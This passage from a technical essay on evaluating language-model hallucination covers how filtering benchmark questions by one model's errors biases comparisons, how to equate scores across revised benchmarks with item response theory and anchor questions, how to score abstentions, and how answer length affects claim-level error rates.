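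So selection probably added little to those two results, but the evidence isn't conclusive. The published figures are rounded, and a smaller real improvement on the flagged set could have hidden some bias. GPT-5.5 Instant also improved less on flagged conversations than on high-stakes ones, but those sets cover different subjects, and OpenAI chose difficult prompts for both.

### Benchmarks built from wrong answers

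The same bias can affect public benchmarks, such as SimpleQA, whose creators keep only the questions that certain models get wrong. SimpleQA's question writers checked each question against four answers from OpenAI models and had to write a new question if none of the four was wrong (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*). For most of the project, all four answers came from versions of GPT-4. Later, one came from GPT-3.5 instead, to let in some easier questions.

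This filter is milder than keeping only one model's errors. If each of the four answers has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, a question has a 34% chance of being included (1 − 0.9⁴), and if each has a 50% chance, the question has a 94% chance. But a question that all the GPT-4 versions reliably answered correctly had almost no chance of being included, even if every other company's models would have gotten it wrong.

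To check for this problem, Wei and colleagues also tested Anthropic's Claude models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% of the questions correctly, compared with 38.2% for GPT-4o, so they concluded that SimpleQA was probably hard for all leading models. That conclusion is reasonable, but the result doesn't show that the test was equally hard for both companies' models. Claude declined 35% of the questions, compared with 1% for GPT-4o, and it was wrong on a smaller share of the questions it attempted (56% versus 61%). Measuring the effect of the filter would require testing both models on the questions that the writers threw away.

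The filter matters most when comparing a GPT-4 model with a newer model. It matters much less for o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, because OpenAI released both after SimpleQA, so neither could have been used to filter the questions. The GPT-5-mini results on forced answers are therefore fairly safe from this bias.

Cleaning up the questions later does not undo the selection. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) made *SimpleQA Verified*, a set of 1,000 prompts, by removing duplicates, correcting errors and balancing the topics in SimpleQA. The questions that were easy for GPT-4 are still missing, because SimpleQA never included them. On this set, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than GPT-5. The old filter may have contributed to that lead if GPT-5 shares some of GPT-4's gaps in knowledge, though probably not much.

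For AA-Omniscience, Jackson and colleagues tested each question on models from many leading labs and used the results to make sure the final set was difficult enough. Using many labs' models is fairer to any one company, but not necessarily to an older generation. A model that was available when they chose the questions may have been used to filter them, while its unreleased successor could not have been. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy was at least 15 percentage points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro's. If Gemini 2.5 Pro was used in the filtering, some of that lead could come from how the questions were selected.

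AA-Omniscience may also favor GPT-5 models because GPT-5 generated, filtered and revised its questions. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the questions' structure and wording might suit these models better than others. GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy in the original results, but this could reflect good knowledge as well as familiar wording.

### What happens to the model used as the filter

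The most direct evidence comes from Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They filtered four existing tests of language understanding with each of 18 models separately. For each filter model, they trained simple classifiers on its internal representations of the questions, then removed the questions that most of these classifiers got right. They then tested all 18 models on the remaining questions.

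Filtering made the tests much harder for every model. On one test, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% when the strongest model was the filter. The ranking also depended on which model was the filter. A model usually fell several places on tests it had filtered, and none rose.

Phang and colleagues used different copies of the models for filtering and for the final tests, and trained them separately, starting from the same base model. The penalty therefore affected close relatives of the filtering model too, and rerunning a model would not have removed it. An AI company's new release may also share a base model with the old one. The two would then probably have many of the same weaknesses, so selecting the old model's errors would give the new one less of an advantage. A successor built on a new base might benefit more, even if it were no better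 overall.

A similar pattern appeared when people, rather than an algorithm, looked for a model's weaknesses. For two rounds of a test called ANLI, people wrote examples meant to fool a model named RoBERTa-Large. Most models scored about as well as random guessing on these examples, but RoBERTa-Large scored markedly lower. Phang and colleagues caution that they had few such tests to study. Their models were also small by current standards and chose from fixed answers instead of writing their own, so the size of the penalty may be quite different for chatbots.

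Filtering can also raise the share of bad questions in a test. Phang and colleagues found that stronger filters left more questions on which human annotators had disagreed about the answer. Suppose 100 of 10,000 questions have a wrong reference answer, and a model gets 90% of the other questions right. If it also gives the true answers to the 100 faulty questions, the grader will mark them all wrong. The filter then keeps 990 sound questions and all 100 faulty ones, so the share of faulty questions rises from 1% to about 9%. A newer model cannot improve on those questions by learning more facts, which makes real progress look smaller.

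To guard against faulty questions, SimpleQA had a second person answer each question independently and dropped it if the two answers differed. The SimpleQA paper estimates that about 3% of the remaining questions are still faulty.

### Why hard test sets are still useful

Serious errors are rare in ordinary use, so a random sample may contain too few to compare two models. If the old model makes a serious error in 1% of its responses and the new one makes 30% fewer, a test on 1,000 random conversations will find about 10 errors from the old model and 7 from the new one, a difference that could easily be chance. On 1,000 hard prompts where the old model's error rate is 40%, the same proportional improvement would reduce the errors from 400 to 280, which is very unlikely to be chance. OpenAI gives a similar reason for its hard sets, describing them as a sensitive research signal.

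Flagged conversations also contain mistakes that people noticed and cared enough about to report. If a model once gave the wrong dose for a common drug, its developer should check that the next model doesn't do the same. The repetition measure suits this check, provided the developer also reruns the old model to see how often it repeats the error. But if the developer trained the new model on the flagged conversations, success may only show that the model has learned those particular answers.

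User reports leave out errors that users did not notice. Someone who asks about an unfamiliar subject may believe a plausible but false answer, so a new model could avoid most of the reported errors and still make as many unnoticed ones as the earlier model. Users may also have reported some correct answers as errors.

### Choosing hard prompts more fairly

One remedy is to give both models the same random sample and keep every prompt that either of them gets wrong. For example, if the old model always fails on 1,000 of 10,000 prompts and the new one always fails on a different 500, their error rates on the combined 1,500 are 67% and 33%, which correctly shows that the old model makes twice as many errors. On the old model's failures alone, the rates would be 100% and 0%. The tester has to keep all the errors from both models, because taking 500 from each would make the models appear tied.

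This approach is difficult with user reports because a new model has no users before launch. After launch, the developer can also run both models on conversations in which users flagged the new model's errors. If the new model does much better than the old one on the old model's flagged conversations and much worse on its own, the two models may simply have different weaknesses.

A third model can also select the prompts, but it should be about equally related to both models being compared. GPT-4 would be a poor choice for comparing GPT-4o with a model from another company. Using several models as filters is better than using one. Phang and colleagues suggest combining a varied group, although this costs more and does not solve the problem of disputed answers. Even a group can give one model too much influence. *Keeping Up with the Language Models* (2023) used three models to find difficult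 examples for a test of social bias. One of them, ELECTRA, got the most examples wrong and so contributed the most candidates to the test.

Testers can also choose difficult questions without using any model, either by picking subjects whose Wikipedia pages get few visits or by asking experts which questions are difficult. Some of these questions will be easy for current models, so the test will need to be larger.

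Whatever hard set a developer uses, it should also publish results from a random sample. OpenAI does this for prohibited content. Before releasing GPT-5.5, it tested the model on both challenging prompts and replayed conversations broadly representative of recent traffic. For hallucinations, OpenAI's May and August system cards included the representative set of fact-heavy conversations, but the hallucination section of the Astra card covers only flagged ones. Reweighting the flagged set to match ordinary traffic can't fill that gap, because the set leaves out conversations in which users reported no errors by the earlier models.

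## Putting scores from different versions of a benchmark on one scale

When the leading models all do well on a benchmark, its publisher often drops the easy questions or writes a new version. If the older model took the old version and the newer model took the new one, their scores may differ only because the questions are different.

### Three revised benchmarks

By August 2025, Vectara's summarization test no longer separated the best models. That month, the company's *Hallucination Leaderboard* listed hallucination rates of 1.4% for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting and 1.5% for GPT-4o. That is a difference of about one summary in a test of 1,000 documents, but TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did* treated it as progress.

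Vectara then replaced the test, and several things changed at once:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | 1,000 short documents, mostly news | More than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, about half of them complex |
| Prompt | Asks for a concise summary of the core information | Also limits the summary to 20% of the text's length and supplies a sentence for declining |
| Basis of the rate | The 831 documents that every model summarized | Whichever articles the model summarized |

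The grader may have changed too. The old leaderboard used version 2.1 of Vectara's detection model, while DEV.co's *hallucination leaderboard*, a third-party guide, refers to version 2.3.

Vectara retested many models on the new version and found much higher hallucination rates, as it had expected, but the size of the increase varied widely. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite went from 2.9% to 3.3%, while OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b went from 2.4% to more than 10%. The two had been nearly tied on the old version, so no formula for converting old rates into new ones could be right for both. Comparing Gemini 2.5 Pro's old rate of 2.6% with Gemini 3 Pro's new rate of 13.6% would suggest that hallucinations had increased fivefold in one generation, but most or all of the difference could come from the change in the test.

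Artificial Analysis revised AA-Omniscience in October 2026. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000. The company removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy, corrected faulty questions, and added new ones. It also replaced the grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with GPT-5.6 Luna. It warns that scores on the two versions are not directly comparable.

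Removing easy questions changes some measures of error but not others. Suppose a model gets 3,000 of 6,000 questions right and 1,500 wrong, and declines the other 1,500. If the publisher removes 1,000 questions that the model gets right, its accuracy falls from 50% to 40%, its overall error rate rises from 25% to 30% and its net score drops from 0.25 to 0.10. Its AA hallucination rate stays at 50%, because that rate is calculated only from the questions the model gets wrong or declines. Most models did get a lower net score on version 1.1, which Artificial Analysis attributes to the questions and not to the models. Claude Fable 5.1's net score rose slightly, from 43 in September to 46, although the two results may come from different reasoning settings.

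With SimpleQA Verified, the average score hardly moved, but only because several changes canceled out. Haas and colleagues tracked Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 score, the harmonic mean of its accuracy and the share of its attempts that were correct, as they cut SimpleQA down:

| After this step | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| Removing shared sources and near-duplicates | 2,664 | 54.4 |
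| Removing sources whose publishers restrict AI training | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| Balancing topics and types of answer | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Removing questions with conflicting sources | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| Accepting a range for numerical answers | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| Dropping easy questions | 1,000 | 55.6 |

The near-duplicates included 119 questions about when towns in Colombia were founded. Accepting a range of numbers as correct raised the score by 1.9 points without changing any questions.

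Haas and colleagues tested 13 models on both versions with the same grading model. Scores fell by 0.3 points on average, but individual changes ranged from −4.4 points for Claude Sonnet 4 to +2.9 for o4-mini. These changes are large enough to distort comparisons between generations. GPT-5 led GPT-4o by 12.1 points on the original questions and by 17.4 on the verified ones, while GPT-5-mini's lead over o4-mini shrank from 3.0 points to 1.2.

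The way Haas and colleagues chose among similar questions probably explains some of this. When several questions shared a source, they preferred one that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered incorrectly. Only the scores of GPT-4o and two newer Claude models fell by a statistically significant amount, which would make sense if this filter lowered the scores of the three models it used and their relatives. But the scores of Google's Gemini 2.5 models hardly fell, so the filter can't be the whole explanation.

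### What equating requires

Organizations that run school and university entrance exams have the same problem, because they use new questions at each sitting but need to compare students from different years. They convert scores from one version, or form, to the scale of another, a procedure called equating. Neil Dorans and Paul Holland listed five requirements for it in *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests* (2000). Both forms must measure the same thing with equal reliability, and it must not matter to a test-taker which form they get. The conversion must be the same for every group of test-takers, and converting a score to the other form's scale and back must return the original score.

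Vectara's two versions probably fail the requirement to measure the same thing. Summarizing a short news story and summarizing a long technical manual both call for accuracy, but the manual also tests how well a model keeps track of details across many pages. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) similarly argues that MMLU-Pro is more than a new form of its predecessor, the widely used multiple-choice test MMLU, because it has different questions, offers more answer options and requires more reasoning.

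Symmetry means that converting a score from the old version to the new one and back must return the original score. Ordinary regression fails this requirement because it pulls predictions toward the average. Using regression to convert a high-scoring model's old score to the new version and back therefore gives a lower score than the original.

The hardest requirement to satisfy with language models is that the same conversion must work for every group. In the SimpleQA data, the two Claude models scored an average of 4.2 points lower on the verified version than on the original, while OpenAI's five reasoning models scored 1.7 points higher. A conversion derived from the Claude models would therefore be off by about six points for OpenAI's reasoning models. Some of that gap may be due to chance, because the verified version has only 1,000 questions.

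Two versions of a benchmark can give different scores even when those scores are highly correlated. Across the 13 models, scores on the two versions of SimpleQA have a correlation of 0.99. Because the scores range from 11 to 56 points, a shift of four points has little effect on the correlation, but it can still be larger than the difference between a model and its successor.

### Three ways to convert a score

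If the same test-takers have taken both forms, a tester can compare the two sets of scores directly. Let *M*₁ and *S*₁ be the mean and standard deviation on the old form, and *M*₂ and *S*₂ those on the new one. An old score *x* then has these equivalents on the new form:

Mean equating: *y* = *x* + (*M*₂ − *M*₁)

Linear equating: *y* = *M*₂ + (*S*₂/*S*₁)(*x* − *M*₁)

Equipercentile equating: *y* = *F*₂⁻¹(*F*₁(*x*))

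Mean equating adds the same number of points to every score. Linear equating also stretches or compresses the scale, so that a model one standard deviation above average on the old form is one standard deviation above average on the new one. Equipercentile equating matches each score on the old form to the score on the new form with the same share of test-takers at or below it, which allows the difference in difficulty to vary along the scale.

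The 13 SimpleQA models have a mean score of 32.4 on the old version and 32.0 on the new one, with standard deviations of 14.0 and 14.5. Mean equating converts an old score of 38.4 to 38.1, and linear equating converts it to 38.3. Equipercentile equating gives 34.9, because 38.4 is the fifth-highest old score and 34.9 is the fifth-highest new one. Both scores belong to GPT-4o, so this conversion applies one model's result to all of them. The equipercentile method works well with thousands of students but is too unstable for a dozen models. Exam statisticians reduce this instability by smoothing the score distributions first, a technique called kernel equating. *Sequential generalized kernel equating* (2026) adapts this technique to a series of test forms taken by groups that differ in ability.

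Linear equating can matter a lot when models improve quickly. METR, which evaluates AI models, publishes a time horizon for each model, which is how long a human expert takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. METR measured seven models on both the original and a revised version of its tasks. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* fitted a line to the logarithms of the two sets of results and found a slope of 1.21, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.02 to 1.39. At that slope, an eightfold improvement on the old version corresponds to about a twelvefold improvement on the new one. Adding a constant to each old result on the log scale would leave the improvement at eightfold, which understates the improvement on the new version.

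### When the tester can rerun the model

A language model can take two forms of the same test, in any order, without remembering the first. Students are seldom asked to do this, and those who did would be tired or better prepared the second time. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025), every model answers every question in a benchmark, so the scales of different sets of questions can be linked through the models' results. In human testing, the links usually have to come from a much smaller overlap.

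If both models are still available, the tester can run the older model on the new version and compare the two results without equating scores. Equating matters most when the developer has retired the older model, or when the publisher has closed the old test and won't run newer models on it. Vectara, for example, omitted models it believed were no longer in broad use from its new leaderboard.

Researchers can sometimes score even a retired model on the new version without equating. All 1,000 questions in SimpleQA Verified come from the original 4,326 in SimpleQA, so anyone who saved a model's answers to SimpleQA can pick out the answers to those 1,000 and grade them by the new rules. The same method works for the questions that AA-Omniscience kept, but not for the ones it added. Vectara published the summaries that models wrote for its old test, so a researcher could run a newer grader on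 them to see how much of the change in rates comes from grading alone.

### Linking two models through anchor questions

When no model has taken both full versions, the only way to link their scores is through anchor questions, which appear in both. Suppose an older model scores 70% on the old version and a newer model scores 70% on the new one. Both answer every question, so each has an error rate of 30%. On the anchor questions, the older model scores 75% and the newer one 85%.

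A tester could report a lead of 10 percentage points, but percentages are awkward for this purpose. Going from 50% to 60% takes less improvement than going from 89% to 99%, which removes ten of the last eleven errors in every hundred answers. The log-odds scale allows for this. It replaces a probability *p* with log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), using the natural logarithm:

| | Older model | Newer model | Difference |
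|---|---|---|---|
| Score on its own version | 70% (0.85) | 70% (0.85) | 0 |
| Score on the anchors | 75% (1.10) | 85% (1.73) | 0.64 |

On the anchors, the newer model is ahead by 0.64 in log-odds. Since the two models scored the same on their own versions, the new version must have been harder by that amount. The tester can then estimate how each model would have done on the other's test. The newer model's log-odds on the old version would be 0.85 + 0.64 = 1.48 (before rounding), or a score of about 81.5%. The older model would have scored about 55% on the new version. Each model had a 30% error rate on its own version, but if both took the same version, the older and newer models' error rates would be 30% and 18.5% on the old one, or 45% and 30% on the new one.

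The estimate is only as precise as the anchor scores. Assuming the two models' chance errors are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the lead with 100 anchors is about 0.64 ± 0.71, which includes zero. With 500 anchors, it narrows to about 0.64 ± 0.32. The anchors should also resemble the rest of the test in topic and difficulty. If they are all about sport, the link will be wrong for a newer model that has mainly improved in medicine.

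### Item response models

The calculation above treats all the questions in a version as equally hard. Item response models give each question its own difficulty. The simplest, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, makes the chance of a correct answer depend on the gap between the model's ability *θ* and the question's difficulty *b*:

*P*(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*θ* − *b*)))

A model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly when its ability equals the question's difficulty. Each unit of ability adds 1 to the log-odds of a correct answer on every question.

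The two-parameter model adds a discrimination *a*, which says how sharply a question separates stronger from weaker test-takers:

*P*(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

If a question has a high *a*, models below a certain ability nearly always get it wrong and models above that level nearly always get it right. A question with *a* close to zero, perhaps because its reference answer is faulty, does little to distinguish stronger models from weaker ones. A three-parameter version adds the chance of guessing correctly, which matters mainly in multiple-choice tests.

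In both models, ability and difficulty affect the predicted answers only through the gap between them. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would not change the predictions, so the zero point is arbitrary. If a tester fits one Rasch model to the old version of the benchmark and another to the new one, the two scales can have different zeros, and an ability of 0.8 on one may not equal 0.8 on the other.

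The tester can calculate the offset between the two scales from the anchors, because their difficulty should be the same in both versions. Suppose three anchors have difficulties of −0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 on the old scale and −1.1, −0.4 and 0.3 on the new one. Each is 0.6 lower on the new scale, so the tester adds 0.6 to every difficulty and ability on the new scale. A model with an ability of 0.8 on the new scale has an ability of 1.4 on the old one.

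In the two-parameter model, the size of the unit is arbitrary too, so the tester needs a multiplier *A* as well as a shift *B*. A common method takes both from the anchor difficulties:

*A* = standard deviation of the old difficulties / standard deviation of the new ones

*B* = mean of the old difficulties − *A* × mean of the new ones

An ability *θ* on the new scale then becomes *Aθ* + *B* on the old one. Alternatively, the tester can fit one model to the data from both versions and require each anchor to have the same parameters in both.

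School tests usually estimate each question's difficulty from the answers of thousands of students. If only 13 AI models have answered a question, the estimate uses 13 answers, many of them from closely related models. Estimating a separate discrimination for each question requires even more data, so the Rasch model is often the safer choice for a small group of AI models.

Item response studies of language models often use multiple-choice tests, in which a model normally has to pick an option. *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024), for example, includes TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. To apply these methods to fabrication, researchers need a record of whether each model answered each question correctly, answered it wrongly or declined. The summary scores that *AbstentionBench* publishes are not detailed enough for this.

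### Joining dozens of benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied a similar formula to whole benchmarks. They gave each model *m* a capability *C* and each benchmark *b* a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, and assumed that

score(*m*, *b*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*α*_b(*C*_m − *D*_b)))

Ho and colleagues used the two-parameter model with a benchmark in place of a question and an average score in place of a single answer. Their data came from the research group Epoch AI and consisted of 1,324 scores for 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The benchmarks don't need to share questions, because the AI models tested on several benchmarks link them. For this reason, the researchers kept only AI models with scores on at least four benchmarks. To fix the scale, they set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to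 0 and its slope to 1.

On this scale, GPT-4o has a capability of 1.77 and GPT-5, at its high setting, has 2.65. The formula predicts that they will score 85% and 93% on WinoGrande, a gap of 8 points. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2.2 and a slope of 3, it predicts 22% and 79%. The improvement in capability is the same in both cases, so the number of points gained means little unless you know the test.

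The formula fits fairly well. Predicted scores explain, on average, 81% of the variation in actual scores for benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% for those with more than 25. But the formula uses a single number to describe everything a model can do. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding test and worse on one involving images. They also think that the method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models have done well yet. And because the method uses average scores, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight.

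The single-number assumption is a bigger obstacle for measuring fabrication. Jackson and colleagues compared models' scores on AA-Omniscience and a general intelligence index, and found that high intelligence did not consistently predict factual reliability. The older Llama 3.1 405B did well on AA-Omniscience despite its modest general scores, while gpt-oss-120b did poorly on it despite high general scores. A tester therefore can't use a scale that combines coding, mathematics and reasoning to estimate how a retired model would have done on a new factuality test. The tester would need to link tests that all measure factual reliability and treat abstentions in the same way.

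### When anchor questions stop being comparable

Anchors work only if their difficulty relative to the other questions stays the same. This can change if an anchor question and its answer have been published, because a newer model may have learned the answer from the test itself during training. The tester would then mistake memorization for general factual knowledge and scale scores on the entire new version incorrectly.

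In the earlier example, suppose that a fifth of the anchors leaked and the newer model gets all of those right. Suppose also that it gets 81.25% of the other anchors right, and would have scored the same on the leaked ones if it hadn't seen them. Its anchor score is still 85% (0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 81.25%). Without the leak, its lead would be 0.37 instead of 0.64, so more than 40% of the apparent improvement would come from questions the newer model had already seen.

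A tester can look for leaks by comparing models' scores on published and private questions. Artificial Analysis did this with 86 models when it launched version 1.1. The models' net scores averaged 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones, with a correlation of 0.991. The average difference is the more useful figure, since a leak that helped every model equally would not lower the correlation. Artificial Analysis had just removed the questions it published with the first version, so most models probably had no chance to learn the new public ones. The comparison therefore mainly shows that the two sets began equally hard. If later models do noticeably better on the public set, that will be good evidence of a leak.

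SimpleQA offers no such comparison, because all its questions are public. A tester could write new questions of the same type and difficulty, or check whether rewording the existing questions removes a newer model's advantage. The second check is weaker, because a model that learned an answer from the test may still recognize the question in new wording.

Facts can also go out of date. Astronomers recognized 146 moons of Saturn until March 2025, when they added 128 more. If a test's reference answer is still 146, a newer model that correctly answers 274 is marked wrong, and the question seems to have become harder. Adding the date to the question prevents this. Questions about recent facts can instead seem to get easier, because an older model may have finished training before those facts became public. Jackson and colleagues recorded when each AA-Omniscience answer first became available,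 and found that fewer than 2% appeared in 2025. They consider it fair for newer training data to earn a higher score. But questions about recent facts still make poor anchors, since their difficulty depends on when a model was trained.

Finally, a question may favor one family of models. Educational researchers say that a question shows differential item functioning if people of equal ability but from different groups have different chances of getting it right. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) notes that international assessments such as PISA and TIMSS have procedures for finding and removing questions whose difficulty changes in translation. To test for this, a researcher can add a term to the item response model:

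log-odds of a correct answer = *a*(*θ* − *b*) + *dG*

Here *G* is 1 for models in the family of interest and 0 for the others. If *d* is clearly different from zero, the question favors or disadvantages that family, and the tester should stop using the question as an anchor. Since the ability estimates may depend on bad anchors, the tester then refits the statistical model without those anchors and repeats the check.

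With few models, this test misses many biased questions. If eight of ten OpenAI models and six of ten Google models of similar ability get a question right, the difference of 20 percentage points is about equal to its standard error. Testing 1,000 unbiased questions at a 5% significance threshold would also flag about 50 of them by chance. The method can't detect a bias that affects every anchor, because it compares each question with the others. If all the anchors suit GPT-5's style of writing, GPT-5 models will seem more able than they are. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* avoids a formal test of each question because matching models by ability across languages is difficult when the language affects their overall performance.

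Anchors can also become too easy for new models. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) chooses as anchors the test prompts on which at least one model in a reference panel succeeds between 20% and 80% of the time. These prompts give good estimates for models within the panel's range of ability, but a much stronger model may succeed on nearly all of them, which makes its exact ability hard to estimate. The method therefore generates new prompts near the limit of that model's ability and adds them to the scale. For a series of benchmark revisions, *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* recommends choosing shared questions or models that cover the whole range of earlier scores and several model families.

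### Three ways to score a skipped question

An item response model needs a right or wrong answer to each question, so a tester must decide what to do with abstentions. The choice can matter more than the equating. Robertson and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B described the same share of subjects correctly, but that Llama declined far more often:

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
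| Correct | 38.8% | 38.8% |
| Wrong | 30.0% | 58.7% |
| Declined (remainder) | 31.2% | 2.5% |
| Score if skipped questions count as wrong | 38.8% | 38.8% |
| Score if skipped questions are left out | 56.4% | 39.8% |

Robertson and colleagues conclude that the two models have equally broad knowledge. That is true only if Llama would have gotten almost all of its skipped questions wrong. Leaving those questions out puts Llama about 17 points ahead, but this assumes it would have done as well on them as on comparable questions it answered.

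Neither assumption holds for GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA. On the log-odds scale, it is 0.31 behind o4-mini if skipped questions count as wrong and 1.05 ahead if they are left out. When both models had to answer, GPT-5-mini was ahead by only 0.10. Counting skips as wrong therefore puts the wrong model ahead, but leaving them out produces a much larger error.

The third approach models skipping as a separate trait. Rebecca Holman and Cees Glas proposed a model of this kind in *Modelling non-ignorable missing-data mechanisms with item response theory models* (2005). In a simple version, each test-taker has an ability *θ* and a tendency to answer *ξ*, and each question has a difficulty *b* and a number *g* that reflects how often people skip it:

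*P*(answers) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*ξ* − *g*)))

*P*(correct, if answered) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*θ* − *b*)))

Ability and the tendency to skip questions may be correlated across test-takers. If the correlation is zero, skipped questions provide no information about ability and can be left out without biasing the ability estimate. If stronger test-takers tend to skip less, each skipped question is weak evidence of lower ability, and the model lowers its estimate. In Holman and Glas's simulations, the bias from ignoring skipped questions grew with the correlation, and modeling both traits together reduced it.

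Norman Rose, Matthias von Davier and Xueli Xu compared ways of scoring omitted answers in *Modeling Nonignorable Missing Data With Item Response Theory (IRT)* (2010), using data from PISA 2006. They warn that counting omitted answers as wrong can distort estimates of both ability and difficulty. Students omit answers for many reasons, including boredom and lack of time, and might well have gotten some of those questions right. A language model's skipped answers more often reflect uncertainty about the answer, which is probably why counting skips as wrong was more accurate for GPT-5-mini.

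The two-trait model is not a complete solution for language models either. Like Choe and colleagues' method, it assumes that whether a language model answers a given question is unrelated to whether it would get it right, though only once both traits are known. This seems untrue of GPT-5-mini. The two-trait model can still allow for skipping hard questions if most language models find the same ones hard and skip them, but not if GPT-5-mini skips questions because of gaps specific to its own knowledge.

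The correlation between the traits is also less stable than it is among students. A developer can train a model to be much more cautious without changing what it knows. If the most knowledgeable models in a sample come from developers that encourage caution, the fitted correlation will be negative, and the method will count abstaining as a sign of knowledge. It would then overestimate the ability of an ignorant model that declines most questions. Testers could check these assumptions directly by requiring the models to answer even a few hundred of the questions.

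### How PISA changed its treatment of unreached questions

Changing the rule for missing answers can affect a trend. PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, made such a change in 2015. Some students run out of time and leave the last questions blank. Up to 2012, PISA ignored these unreached questions when it estimated how difficult each question was, but counted them as wrong when it estimated students' ability. From 2015 it ignored them in both calculations, but used the number of unreached questions as background information about each student, as a simple way to allow for a link between speed and ability.

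Suppose a student reaches 50 of 60 questions and gets 30 right. The score is 50% under the old rule and 60% under the new one. A student who finishes the test with 30 right answers gets 50% under both. A country where many students run out of time therefore gains from the change relative to one where nearly everyone finishes, even if no student has learned more. The old rule also rewarded students who guessed at random in the last minute over those who left the same questions blank.

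The new rule was one of several changes in 2015, when PISA also moved to computers in most countries and adopted a more flexible item response model. In mathematics, Taiwan's average fell by 18 points between 2012 and 2015 and Vietnam's by 17. In *PISA 2015 Results (Volume I)* (2016), the OECD attributed most of both declines to the new scaling methods. Because the OECD changed several parts of the scaling at once, these figures do not show how much of either decline came from the new treatment of unreached questions.

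The OECD could make this correction because it still had the students' individual answers and could rescale the 2012 results with the new method. The publisher of a factual benchmark can do the same after changing how it scores abstentions, as long as it has kept every model's answer to every question. If it has kept only the final scores, models that their developers have since retired will stay on the old scale.

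## Answer length and the number of claims

A SimpleQA question asks for one fact. When a user asks for a biography or an explanation of a tax rule, the number of claims depends on how much the model writes, and each additional claim may be false. A newer model can therefore give fewer answers that contain errors just by writing less.

### How testers score a long answer

Many methods descend from FActScore, which Sewon Min, Kalpesh Krishna and colleagues introduced in 2023 to grade biographies. It has three steps:

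1. A language model splits the biography into claims that each state a single fact. The sentence "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1867, won two Nobel Prizes" contains three.
2. A model checks each claim against Wikipedia.
3. The tester calculates the share of supported claims in each biography and averages these shares, leaving out biographies that the model declined to write.

Jerry Wei, Chengrun Yang and colleagues extended the approach to other subjects in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024). Their test, LongFact, has 2,280 prompts on 38 topics. Their scoring method, SAFE, rewrites each claim to make sense on its own, for example by replacing "she" with a name. It then drops claims irrelevant to the prompt and checks the rest with Google Search.

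Newer methods keep this structure. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a version in which o3 lists the relevant claims in an answer and groups them into batches of ten. Another instance of o3 then searches the web and marks each claim true, false or unsure. VeriFastScore, also from 2025, trains a small model to extract and check all the claims in one pass, which is faster.

In *HalluScore* (Alansari and Luqman, 2026), human annotators graded the answers of 17 models to questions in Arabic. They had a separate label for answers that address the question but add false facts. A grader that looked only for the reference answer would miss those additions.

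A claim-level error rate depends on how finely the tester splits the text. If the sentence about Curie gives the wrong birth year, one of its three claims is false. If the tester counts her place and year of birth as a single claim, one of two is false. Filler also lowers the rate by adding true claims that take no special knowledge to write, such as "Curie was an influential scientist."

The error rate also depends on how testers combine answers. Suppose a model writes one answer with 2 claims, both true, and another with 18 claims, 6 of them false. Pooling all the claims gives an error rate of 6/20, or 30%. Averaging the two answers' rates, as FActScore does, gives 17%. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, reports the percentage of false claims "across responses", which suggests that the company pools them. A pooled rate rises if a model writes its longest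 answers on the subjects it knows least about.

### Giving credit for true claims

Precision is the share of a model's claims that are true. A model can raise its precision by including only the few facts it is most likely to get right, so scoring on precision alone favors short answers.

This makes some published results hard to interpret. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, a chart of claim-level error rates, shows that o3 got 24.2% of its claims wrong on biography prompts from FActScore, while the older GPT-4o got 5.6% wrong. The chart does not give the number of claims, so GPT-4o may have been more accurate about these people, or it may have said less about them. The chart also shows GPT-4o's successor, gpt-5-main, doing slightly worse than GPT-4o at 6.9%, although gpt-5-main had the lower rate on real ChatGPT prompts with web access.

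To give credit for how much a model says, Jerry Wei and colleagues proposed a score called F1@K. Let *S* be the number of true claims in an answer, *T* the total number of claims, and *K* the number of true claims a reader would want:

Precision = *S* / *T*

Recall = *S* / *K*, or 1 if *S* is larger than *K*

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In a hypothetical comparison, the newer model writes a much shorter answer than the older one:

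| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 40 | 10 |
| True claims | 36 | 10 |
| Precision | 90% | 100% |
| F1@64 | 0.69 | 0.27 |
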